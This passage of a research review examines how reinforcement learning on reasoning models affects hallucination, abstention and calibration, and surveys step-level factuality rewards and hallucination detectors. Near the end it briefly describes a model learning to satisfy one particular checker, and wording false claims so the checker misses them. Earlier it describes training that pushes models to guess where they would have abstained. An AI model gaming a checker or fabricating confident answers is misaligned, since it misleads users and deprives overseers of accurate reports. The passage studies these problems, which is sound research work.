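In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with GRPO. They found that tokens with a positive advantage, like those at +1.73 in the Voss example, lower entropy the most. Before training, the model generally gave its right answers a higher probability than its wrong ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller, so the model was more confident in its errors and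 its confidence was a less reliable sign of whether an answer was right. Penalising entropy made this worse, while an entropy bonus improved it.

Some training settings prevent this fall in entropy. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and when Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy increased during training. In another run, they held entropy near its original level, and accuracy on the AIME competition still improved and overtook that of the ordinary run. A model can therefore learn from outcome rewards with high or low entropy.

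These results come from mathematics, and average entropy is a crude measure. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that it combines correct chains with incorrect ones and reasoning with formatting. The paper also raises the question of whether a more certain model has learned to avoid errors or has only stopped exploring alternatives. Still, entropy changes in the opposite direction from the one the second theorem requires. If outcome rewards make factual errors worse, the reason is more likely to be overconfidence than randomness.

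The third theorem comes closer to this. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, it never earns a reward, so training never changes that answer. The same is true under GRPO, because when all eight chains are wrong, all eight rewards equal the mean and every advantage is zero. This explains well why training can leave a confident error in place. But the model would have had that error before training, so the theorem does not explain why errors would become more common.

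The three theorems also don't explain what happens inside a chain, since they would apply equally to a model that answered in one word. A better argument for Li and Ng's conclusion is the credit problem, in which a fabricated step is rewarded because the final answer is right. This problem is also the main motivation for their training method, which scores each step against evidence.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning, together and apart

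Developers have reported mixed results. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1 did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 hallucinated more than the older o1, but later reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer false answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tried to explain why the DeepSeek and OpenAI reports conflict. They suspected that the training sequence mattered. Some developers first train a model on written reasoning chains (a "cold start") and then use reinforcement learning, while others use only one of the two. The researchers compared twelve reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on 17,944 TriviaQA questions. A Qwen3-32B model graded the answers.

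| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Both | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
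| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Supervised only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Supervised only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Supervised only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Supervised only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Supervised only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

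All four models that received both kinds of training improved on both tests. The other eight each lost accuracy on at least one test, and each model's average across the two tests fell.

The columns are not true "before" and "after" measurements. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers compared the same model with its thinking mode off and on. Because that model had already been through both kinds of training, the comparison shows the benefit of writing a chain, not the effect of training. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller GLM model with models that had already learned to follow instructions. They compared all the models that lost accuracy with base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions and answered with the help of three worked examples.

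GLM-4-Z1-32B is the only model that had both kinds of training and was compared with a base model. It still gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA, although its 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA could be due to chance. So the choice of counterpart probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but the conclusion that the combination protects a model would then rest on one example. Yao and colleagues trained no models and acknowledge that a proper test would hold the data and training length constant.

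Their results also include only the share of correct answers, so they do not separate abstentions from false answers. They show that some training lowers recall, but not that it increases false statements.

### Repetition, mismatched answers and confidence

Yao and colleagues identified two behaviours that might explain the losses. In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same faulty idea and sometimes runs out of space before it answers. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one the chain reached.

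DeepMath-Zero showed flaw repetition when asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear. It invented a line beginning "Life is a game of fear", then repeated it with small changes and never gave an answer. A distilled Qwen model showed mismatch when asked who founded the jazz band Red Hot Peppers. It settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning chain but named Fred Hager in its answer. The paper lists Keppard as the right answer, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.

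Flaw repetition is a clear failure to correct a false claim, which is the third link in the proposed mechanism. Mismatch breaks the fourth link, because the answer does not follow from what the chain states. Claims in such a chain might not affect the answer, whether they are true or false.

Another model then checked how many wrong answers showed each behaviour:

| Model | Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
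|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| Distilled Qwen | Supervised only | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

Both behaviours are more common in DeepMath-Zero than in the GLM model, but more than three-quarters of the wrong answers in every row show neither. On TriviaQA, the two behaviours affected about 12.5% of all DeepMath-Zero's answers. Even if all of those answers would otherwise have been right, the behaviours would explain only about 12.5 of the 20.1 points it lost.

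Model size may explain some of the differences between the rows. The GLM model has 32 billion parameters and DeepMath-Zero has 7 billion. The paper lists the distilled model at 7 billion parameters in its results table but at 32 billion in the text.

The researchers also tested calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured confidence as the share of replies that agreed with the most common answer. If a model gave the same answer eight times out of ten, and such answers were right only 60% of the time, the gap would be 20 points. The average gap was smaller for GLM-4-Z1-32B than for its base model (12.0 points compared with 14.6). It was larger for DeepMath-Zero, by 4.2 points, and for two models with only supervised training, by 7.3 and 1.5 points.

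This agrees with what Jin and colleagues found in mathematics, at least for the model trained by reinforcement learning alone. But not all the differences are large, and the sampling settings varied between models. A lower temperature can by itself raise the measured confidence, because it makes ten replies agree more often whether or not they are right.

A last experiment was meant to test whether the models had lost their internal representation of uncertainty or only failed to express it. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They report that the probe was less accurate for models with only one kind of training. But nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are identical to the same models' TriviaQA accuracies. For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, both are 15.5%. A probe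 that always predicted that this model would answer incorrectly would have been right about 84.5% of the time, so a working probe could not have scored 15.5%. The table probably contains the wrong numbers, and its results should be set aside.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 improves in one study and gets worse in another

Yao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 answered more factual questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3, while Li and Ng found that R1 was less truthful on all three of their tests. Both results can be correct because the tests require different things.

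SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall, which a chain can improve by retrieving related facts. TruthfulQA and HaluEval test whether a model resists a popular misconception or a plausible false answer, and a long chain gives the model more opportunity to reason its way to either. Li and Ng's results do not show that this happened often, but it would explain how a model could recall more correct answers and also accept more false ones.

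Yao and colleagues also ran both DeepSeek models at a temperature of 0.6 and had a language model grade the meaning of each answer, while Li and Ng used a temperature of 1.0 and relied on answer markers. DeepSeek-R1's HaluEval score of 51.8% is close to random guessing, which would be surprisingly poor for a model that outperforms DeepSeek-V3 at recall. Running DeepSeek-R1 on Li and Ng's tests at the lower temperature, with a more lenient method of reading its answers, would show how much of the decline remains.

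The improvement in recall is the better supported of the two results. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues found the same improvement on two other tests, at a temperature of 0.8, in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025). When asked for a direct answer, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.3% on PopQA, compared with 43.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On a multiple-choice test about medical codes, R1 scored 77.8% and V3 scored 54.1%.

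### How reinforcement learning can improve recall

Zhang and colleagues compared each of eight reasoning models with an ordinary model from the same family. When prompted for a direct answer, the reasoning models did at least as well on every test. The researchers think reasoning models have learned to search their memory in an orderly way. For example, when asked what the medical code 57.95 stands for, an ordinary model tried to recall the description directly and got it wrong. The reasoning model first recalled the chapter of the code book, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the right procedure, replacing a urinary catheter.

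If this explanation is right, ordinary models should improve when prompted to search in the same way, and they did. On the medical codes, a prompt that asked for each level of the hierarchy cut DeepSeek-R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 from 23.7 to 7.5 points, so much of the knowledge was already in DeepSeek-V3.

More reasoning steps did not help with every question. In another test, the models had to trace two patent codes back to the nearest category that contained both. DeepSeek-V3 recalled the path better than DeepSeek-R1 when it was only two steps long, scoring 0.865 out of 1 against 0.725, but DeepSeek-R1 did better from four steps onwards. The test had only 20 questions at each path length, so the exact length at which DeepSeek-R1 overtakes DeepSeek-V3 is uncertain.

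The models in these pairs differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the researchers also trained two Qwen3 models. For training, they chose PopQA facts that the models got wrong in all three attempts and whose parts never appeared together in a large body of web text. For testing, they chose facts that the models also got wrong all three times but that were common in the text. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so a model could not reuse a pattern from training, such as the usual answer to questions about occupations.

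After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 0.96% after supervised training on the same data. For the larger model, the figures were 7.05% and 0.64%. Both models started at 0% because the researchers had selected questions that the models got wrong in three attempts. Even without training, the models would have answered some of these questions correctly on a fourth attempt, but the low scores after supervised training suggest that this effect was small.

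Several variants of the training showed which part mattered:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Recall on the test facts |
|---|---|
| Imitates the supplied answers | 0.96% |
| Imitates its own right answers, collected once | 2.40% |
| Imitates its own right answers, collected again for each batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO with chains collected once | 3.37% |
| GRPO with new chains for each pass through the data | 7.69% |
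| GRPO with new chains before every update | 10.1% |

Most of the gain came from training repeatedly on fresh attempts. Penalising wrong chains added little, since the model did almost as well when it learned only from its successful attempts. Both of the best variants based the reward on the answer alone. Ma and Hewitt likewise improved recall by rewarding answers to trivia questions. Outcome rewards can therefore make a model better at recalling facts despite the credit problem.

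Reinforcement learning may still make the model worse at admitting ignorance. The model had probably never seen the training facts, so many of the answers it was rewarded for must have been lucky guesses or inferences. If the trained model also guessed where it had previously abstained, its recall and its number of false statements would both rise, but the results include only correct answers.

### What distilled models copy

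The distilled models in the same study did less well. On the medical codes, when the prompt asked for a direct answer, the four versions of Qwen2.5-32B scored 22.1% (base), 37.5% (distilled), 37.9% (instruction-tuned) and 48.2% (reasoning). Distillation improved on the base model, unlike in most of Yao and colleagues' comparisons. But when the prompt let the models reason freely by asking for an explanation with the answer, the distilled model gained only half a point, while the instruction-tuned model gained almost ten.

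Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers to find out what caused the errors. In 80% of them, the model wrote phrases such as "wait", as if it were reconsidering, but kept its first guess. It compared the alternatives with that guess and rejected them for superficial reasons. In the other 20%, it moved between several answers and chose a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 would work down through codes 81, 81.3 and 81.36, but the distilled model often stopped at the first level or skipped the hierarchy altogether.

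The student apparently learned to imitate reflection without learning to revise its answers. That matches Kang and colleagues' finding in mathematics, where training on examples of self-correction did not make models more likely to correct themselves. However, the researchers who studied the student read only its wrong answers. When it abandoned a bad first guess, its final answer would often have been right and so excluded from the sample. They also report no equivalent count for DeepSeek-R1's own errors, so we can't tell from the 80% figure how much worse the student is than the teacher.

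Distillation might also have erased facts. A rough check is to measure how much training changed a model's parameters. Yao and colleagues found the smallest average change in DeepMath-Zero, which lost 20 points on TriviaQA, and a change almost 300 times as large in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which improved. A large parameter change evidently doesn't necessarily harm recall. Zhang and colleagues compared activations and found that training changed how models represented questions more than how they represented statements of the facts. The distilled model's representations of both differed most from the base model's. These results don't prove that the facts survived, but they are consistent with the models losing some access to their knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

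### The loss of "I don't know"

In the Voss example, the chain that admitted ignorance got an advantage of −0.58. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how penalizing such admissions affects a model over a full training run. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Because all the problems had answers, a guess could earn a reward but "I don't know" never could.

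The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions. Refusal rates, already low before training, fell for all four models on all three tests. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this drop the "hallucination tax".

One of their examples shows the unsupported claim entering the chain. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 and 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The original problem stated that the list began with 1, but the researchers had deleted this. After ordinary training, the model assumed that there had been 18 numbers and stated this as a fact. Its algebra from there was correct and gave 37, but a list of 35 numbers starting at 18 would fit equally well, with 21 as the erased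 number. Everything after the assumption was therefore a propagated error.

To counter this, Shi and colleagues replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them by deleting or blurring information, or by adding impossible conditions. A share of 10% had a large effect on three of the four models:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
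|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Refusals, unanswerable competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Refusals, unanswerable questions of fact | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Accuracy, grade-school maths | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

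The first figure in each cell is for ordinary training, and the second is for training with the unanswerable problems. The smallest model began to refuse reliably only when these problems made up 30% of the data. Larger shares reduced accuracy on answerable problems more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

Some of that loss may come from faulty data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini produced and found that about 13% did not meet the standard for an unanswerable question. If such a problem still had an answer, training rewarded the model for refusing to solve it.

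Shi and colleagues believe that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because the refusals carried over from maths to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But the study includes no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every question outside mathematics would score 100% on the factual test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%. The accuracy scores rule out such blanket refusal only in mathematics. Running the same models on TriviaQA would show whether they can still distinguish factual questions that nobody can answer from ones they could answer.

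The tax results from what the training rewarded and does not require a long chain. But a chain can make a guess look like a conclusion. In the blackboard problem, for example, several lines of correct algebra followed one invented number.

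## Checking and rewarding the support for each step

In the blackboard problem, the algebra was correct but one number was invented. An outcome reward applies equally to every line of the solution, while a step-level reward can single out the invented number if some method can check each step.

Checking each step is a possible remedy and a way to test the proposed mechanism. If fabricated claims cause many wrong answers, a model that learns to make fewer such claims should answer more questions correctly.

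### Fresh errors and propagated errors

A checker that asks only whether each statement is true will flag a false premise and everything that correctly follows from it. To find the step that needs correcting, it must also ask whether each step follows from its premises, meaning the earlier statements it uses. Here is another chain about Ida Voss, who was born in 1871:

| Step | Premises | Does it follow from its premises or a reliable source? | Are its premises sound? | Verdict |
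|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bridge opened in 1912. | None | Yes, a reference work gives this year | Not applicable | Sound |
| 2. Voss was born in 1881. | None | No | Not applicable | Fresh error |
| 3. She was 31 when the bridge opened. | 1 and 2 | Yes | No | Propagated error |
| 4. At 31, she cannot have built a bridge before. | 3 | No | No | Fresh error |

Correcting the birth year would fix step 3 but not step 4, because neither 31 nor 41 is too young to have built an earlier bridge. A step that follows an error can therefore also contain a new error of its own.

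Finding the premises is often the hard part, because models rarely mark which earlier steps they are using. If the checker missed that step 3 relies on step 2, it would wrongly flag the age as unsupported.

Two fresh errors can also cancel out. If the model had miscalculated 1912 − 1881 as 41, it would have reached the right answer despite using a false year and received the full outcome reward.

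A checker's judgements are seldom certain, so it may work with probabilities. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the opening year being correct, 30% to the birth year and 99% to the subtraction. If these judgements are independent, the chance that step 3 is sound is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.99, or about 28%. If the checker assessed only the subtraction, it would put that chance at 99%.

### A running signal for the whole chain

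*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction using a model's internal activations. (The lead author, Haolang Lu, also led the RFC audit.) The method gives each sentence two scores as the model writes it. The step score estimates whether the sentence introduces something false or unsupported, and the prefix score estimates whether the chain so far has gone wrong. In the Voss chain, both scores should rise at step 2. At step 3, the step score should fall while the prefix score should stay high.

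The researchers average the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first because later tokens carry more information about the whole sentence. A probe turns this average into the step score, and a second probe uses both the average and the step score to produce the prefix score. Training penalizes the second probe if the prefix score is lower than a high step score, but not for the reverse, so the prefix score can respond quickly to an error.

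Claude 4.5 labelled more than 200,000 steps in chains by three models, mostly to provide training data for the probes. The last column shows how often the final prefix score correctly indicated whether the answer was false:

| Model | Steps that introduce an error | Steps at which the chain has gone wrong | Chains with a false answer | Accuracy of the final prefix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.8% | 59.0% | 73.5% | 78.0% |
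| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 36.0% | 50.7% | 66.6% | 76.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.7% | 27.6% | 48.3% | 87.5% |

For each model, the second figure is 14 to 20 percentage points higher than the first, so at least that share of steps introduced no error but came when the chain was already on a wrong course. This supports the idea that errors persist, although the labelling may exaggerate how much they do. The labels took into account whether the final answer was right, and the researchers removed chains with changes of state they considered illogical, such as a sudden recovery.

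The accuracy figures also need a baseline. If the test chains had the same mix of answers, a detector that called every Llama answer false would be right 73.5% of the time, only 4.5 points below the probe. The signal is much more informative for the distilled DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model of the three, because constant guessing would score only about 52% there. But a simpler probe that averaged all the activations scored 87.4% on that model, almost the same as the new method.

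The step probe found only about a third of the errors in the first third of Llama's chains, compared with over 80% in the last third. Detection would be most useful early, since early corrections in the RFC audit influenced the rest of the chain more than late ones did.

In one example, the step score dropped as soon as the model corrected itself, but the prefix score fell only after several more correct steps. Lu and colleagues conclude that a hallucinated state builds up quickly and fades slowly. Their evidence is a handful of selected chains, and the delay could come from the probe rather than the model.

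### When a false claim looks certain

Some detectors read activations, which requires access to the model's internals. Others look for disagreement between several answers to the same question. In the RFC audit, Lu and colleagues compared seven detectors of both kinds. The table includes AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated output higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 50%.

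| Detector | What it uses | Accuracy | AUROC | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | 53.24% | 53.14% | Minutes |
| Attention strength | How widely the model's attention is spread | 54.13% | 45.87% | Minutes |
| Spectral entropy | Patterns in the model's internal signals | 61.59% | 50.14% | Minutes |
| HDM2 | A separate model trained to detect hallucinations | 36.67% | 45.47% | Minutes |
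| CCP | Token probabilities, interpreted by meaning | 43.18% | 41.24% | Hours |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement between sampled outputs | 54.67% | 71.43% | Hours |
| Semantic entropy | Variety of meanings among sampled outputs | 78.95% | 85.23% | Days |

Only the last two detectors had an AUROC clearly better than guessing. The paper's introduction says every method except the best scored below 55%, but its results list SelfCheckGPT at 71.43%. Semantic entropy was the most accurate and by far the slowest, taking up to two hours for a text of 1,014 tokens.

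To calculate semantic entropy, the detector samples several outputs, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the share of outputs in each group. Suppose a model gives Voss's birth year 20 times. If it gives ten different years twice each, H is about 2.3, which correctly signals a guess. If it says 1881 eighteen times and two other years once each, H is only about 0.4. The model then looks as if it knows the answer, although 1881 is wrong.

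Lu and colleagues found false chains that had lower semantic entropy than correct ones. After reading the false chains, they concluded that the model had kept trying to correct the same false claim, which made its text less varied. But a model that has learned a wrong association can also give the same wrong answer every time without any reflection.

Their selection of questions made such cases common, because Type I consisted of questions that DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly got wrong in a consistent way. Detectors that rely on disagreement are bound to struggle with these questions, and their accuracy on Type I was 42.86%. They would probably do better on errors that vary between attempts.

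### Scoring sentences against evidence

A detector can also supply a reward during training. Accuracy rose only slightly when Gekhman and colleagues simulated selecting chains whose facts had passed a check, but a reward could change which claims a model makes in the first place.

Li and Ng call their version of this idea Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). Each factual training question comes with passages from Wikipedia. An automatic checker gives a sentence in the chain +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward is

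R = answer score + average sentence score

where the answer score is the usual outcome reward of 1 or 0. If the passages give the correct dates for Voss and her bridge, three possible chains would score as follows:

| Chain | Sentence scores | Answer score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Voss, gives 1871, concludes 41 | +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Names Voss, gives 1881, concludes 31 | +1, −1, −1 | 0 | −0.33 |
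| Names Voss, admits not knowing her birth year | +1, 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Unlike an outcome reward alone, these rewards give guessing a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the guess has more than about a 36% chance of being right. Li and Ng did not measure abstention, but their reward could encourage it.

FSPO then uses the total reward to calculate each chain's advantage A, as in GRPO, and adjusts it sentence by sentence:

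| Chain | Supported sentence | Neutral sentence | Contradicted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than average (A above 0) | A | A | −A |
| Worse than average (A below 0) | −A | A | A |

If a bad chain has an advantage of −0.58, its correct statement that Voss designed the bridge gets +0.58, while the false birth year keeps −0.58. In a good chain, a contradicted sentence becomes less likely even though the answer was right. This addresses the credit problem. The model can also learn from the reward when all eight answers are wrong, as long as their average sentence scores differ.

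FSPO discourages claims that contradict the evidence, but it can still encourage fabricated claims that the evidence doesn't address. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by inventing a biography that gives the year 1871. If the passages neither mention the biography nor rule it out, the checker should label the sentence neutral, and the sentence keeps the chain's positive advantage.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions with evidence and about 8,500 maths problems with the ordinary outcome reward:

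| Model, before → after FSPO | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

These gains reflect everything the models learned in training, including how to format an answer. Better formatting may account for much of the gain on HaluEval, where all three models began below chance. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA could come from the models abstaining more often, which that test counts as truthful.

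For a fairer comparison, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data using GRPO with the outcome reward alone. They report that FSPO did better on both HaluEval and MATH-500. FSPO also outperformed a version that used the combined reward without changing the signs for individual sentences. FSPO and GRPO produced chains of similar length, but FSPO's had higher factuality scores, so the model did not improve its score just by writing less. However, that score measures what FSPO trained the model to do, so it is weaker evidence than an independent check.

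### Using the model's other attempts

When no reference text is available, a training method can compare a model's attempts with one another. Hu and colleagues do this with Step-level Self-Consistency GRPO (SSC-GRPO). They reason that if most errors in a chain concern facts the model has learned, its other attempts will often contain the correct version.

In SSC-GRPO, the model compares each step with every other chain in the group and scores the comparison +1 if the other chain supports the step, −1 if it contradicts the step and 0 otherwise. The method then multiplies each score by 0.8 if the other chain reached the right answer, or 0.2 if it did not, and adds up the results.

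Suppose two of eight chains say that Voss was born in 1871 and answer correctly. Three say 1881, two give other wrong years and one abstains. The two possible birth years would score as follows:

| Birth year in the step | All chains weighted equally | Right chains weighted more heavily |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2 |
| 1881 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = −1.6 |

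With equal weights, the more popular false year would score higher. The extra weight on successful chains reverses this.

These scores change the advantages only slightly. If a step's score is z standard deviations above the average for its chain, SSC-GRPO multiplies its advantage by

1 + 0.05z if A is positive, or 1 − 0.05z if A is negative

and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. A false step in a successful chain therefore gets less encouragement but never a penalty, unlike in FSPO. When the researchers removed the scaling and the limits, training became unstable, and the resulting model was no better than the untrained one on any of four maths tests.

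Hu and colleagues trained three models with their method, with FSPO and with the outcome reward alone, all on the same data. The table averages their results on HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA:

| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward | FSPO | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.2% | 26.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.4% | 47.4% | 47.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.9% | 44.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |

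SSC-GRPO beat the outcome reward by 1.3 to 1.6 points on average and did better in all nine individual comparisons. FSPO's advantage was smaller and disappeared for one model. Hu and colleagues were testing FSPO as a rival method, on models that Li and Ng had not used, so it might have done better with different settings. Even so, the large gains in Li and Ng's main comparison are a poor guide to how much sentence scores add to ordinary training.

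The outcome reward alone also improved every model on all three tests. This counts against Li and Ng's claim that outcome rewards make models hallucinate more. But the training data included 2,000 HotpotQA questions, so the result may not hold for models trained only on mathematics.

Hu and colleagues repeated their classification of wrong maths answers to see which errors had changed. After SSC-GRPO, context-sensitive errors by Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 22.76% of all answers to 16.90%, while knowledge gaps fell only from 3.80% to 3.18%. The fall in context-sensitive errors was about as large as the whole gain in accuracy, from 66.32% to 72.24%. This is what we would expect if the model learned to use its knowledge more reliably. But they published no such breakdown for the model trained on the outcome reward, which also improved in maths, so the step scores may have caused only part of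 the change.

Comparing the chains increased the time per training update by over 40%. The model's judgements were also imperfect. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 to review a sample, it agreed with at least 95% of the "supported" verdicts but only 71% to 76% of the "contradicted" ones, so more than a fifth of the "contradicted" verdicts were probably wrong.

### Rewarding accurate claims in chemistry

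The largest reported reduction in fabricated claims comes from *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, published in July 2026. Chemistry suits this kind of training because a program can check many claims exactly. For example, it can check a claim that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid by looking for that group of atoms in the molecule's structure.

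The researchers extracted claims about such functional groups using a fixed set of names and rules. They counted a claim as fabricated if the group was absent from every structure relevant to the task, which could include the molecule in the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. They then measured the share of fabricated claims at four stages of one model's training, using 16,107 responses at each stage:

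| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After supervised training on chemistry chains | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate claims (Chem-R-Faithful) | 4.3% |

Supervised training reduced fabrication, and further training that rewarded only the answer left fabrication almost unchanged. This is the result to expect from the credit problem when false claims make little difference to the answer.

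In one task, Chem-R had to write out a molecule's structure from a description. It got 41% of the molecules exactly right, but about 31% of those correct answers came with at least one fabricated claim. Based on the published percentages, the same was true of about 37% of the wrong answers, so a fabricated claim was only a weak sign that the answer was wrong.

The final training stage used this reward:

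R = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer + 0.4 × (1 − hallucination score / 100) + 0.2 × grounding

The answer term counted only if the checker found no fabricated claim in the chain. A model that reached the right molecule but invented a functional group lost the whole 0.4. The hallucination score covered several kinds of error in both the chain and the answer. The last term rewarded the model for making claims that the checker could verify:

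grounding = 2 × min(v, 5) / 5 × v / (v + f)

where v is the number of different functional groups verified and f the number fabricated. One verified group earns 0.4, and five earn the maximum of 2. Five verified and five fabricated groups earn 1. Repeating a claim or verifying a sixth group adds nothing.

After this training, about 84% to 91% of chains had no detected fabrication, depending on which of the four types of task the model was doing. The chains stayed about as long as before, so the model did not achieve this by writing less. Its task performance did not measurably decline.

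The share of fabricated claims fell by about four-fifths, but performance stayed about the same. If those claims had caused many of Chem-R's mistakes, as the proposed mechanism implies, its answers should have clearly improved. This result agrees with the earlier finding that corrupting such claims rarely changed an answer, although false claims may matter more in closed-book recall.

Other parts of the chain did affect the answer. Chem-R often drafts fragments of a molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. The researchers took chains that contained a draft and led to a right answer, then replaced either the draft or the names of functional groups with something false:

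| Model | Answers that became wrong after a false draft | Answers that became wrong after false group names |
|---|---|---|
| Chem-R | 11.4% | 5.7% |
| Chem-R-Faithful | 31.9% | 1.8% |

Training the model to make accurate claims about functional groups made its answers depend more on the drafts, but no more on those claims. So whether a false step does harm depends on which parts of the chain the model uses, and a reader may not be able to tell that from the text.

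The model may also have learned a shortcut, which is to choose a structure early and then describe the groups in it. The share of chains that contained the complete final structure rose from 14% to 22%. When the task is to write a molecule from a description, the checker accepts any group that appears in the model's own answer, even if the answer is wrong. A low fabrication rate can therefore result from chains that match their answers, whether or not those answers are right.

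The same checker supplied both the training reward and the final measurements, so the model may have learned to satisfy that particular checker. The researchers trained Chem-R-Faithful only once, from one starting model, and present it as a proof of concept.

### Errors and loopholes in the reward

Any checker makes mistakes, and these can matter more as a model improves. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 20 of a model's 100 claims are false, the checker flags 18 false claims and 4 true ones. Once training has reduced the false claims to 4, the checker flags about 4 false claims and 5 true ones, so more than half of the penalties fall on true claims.

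In the chemistry study, an author with expertise in the field reviewed 257 of the claims the program extracted and judged 249 of the extractions correct. The author did not check for claims the program had missed. A model could therefore lower its measured fabrication rate by wording false claims in ways the program does not recognise.

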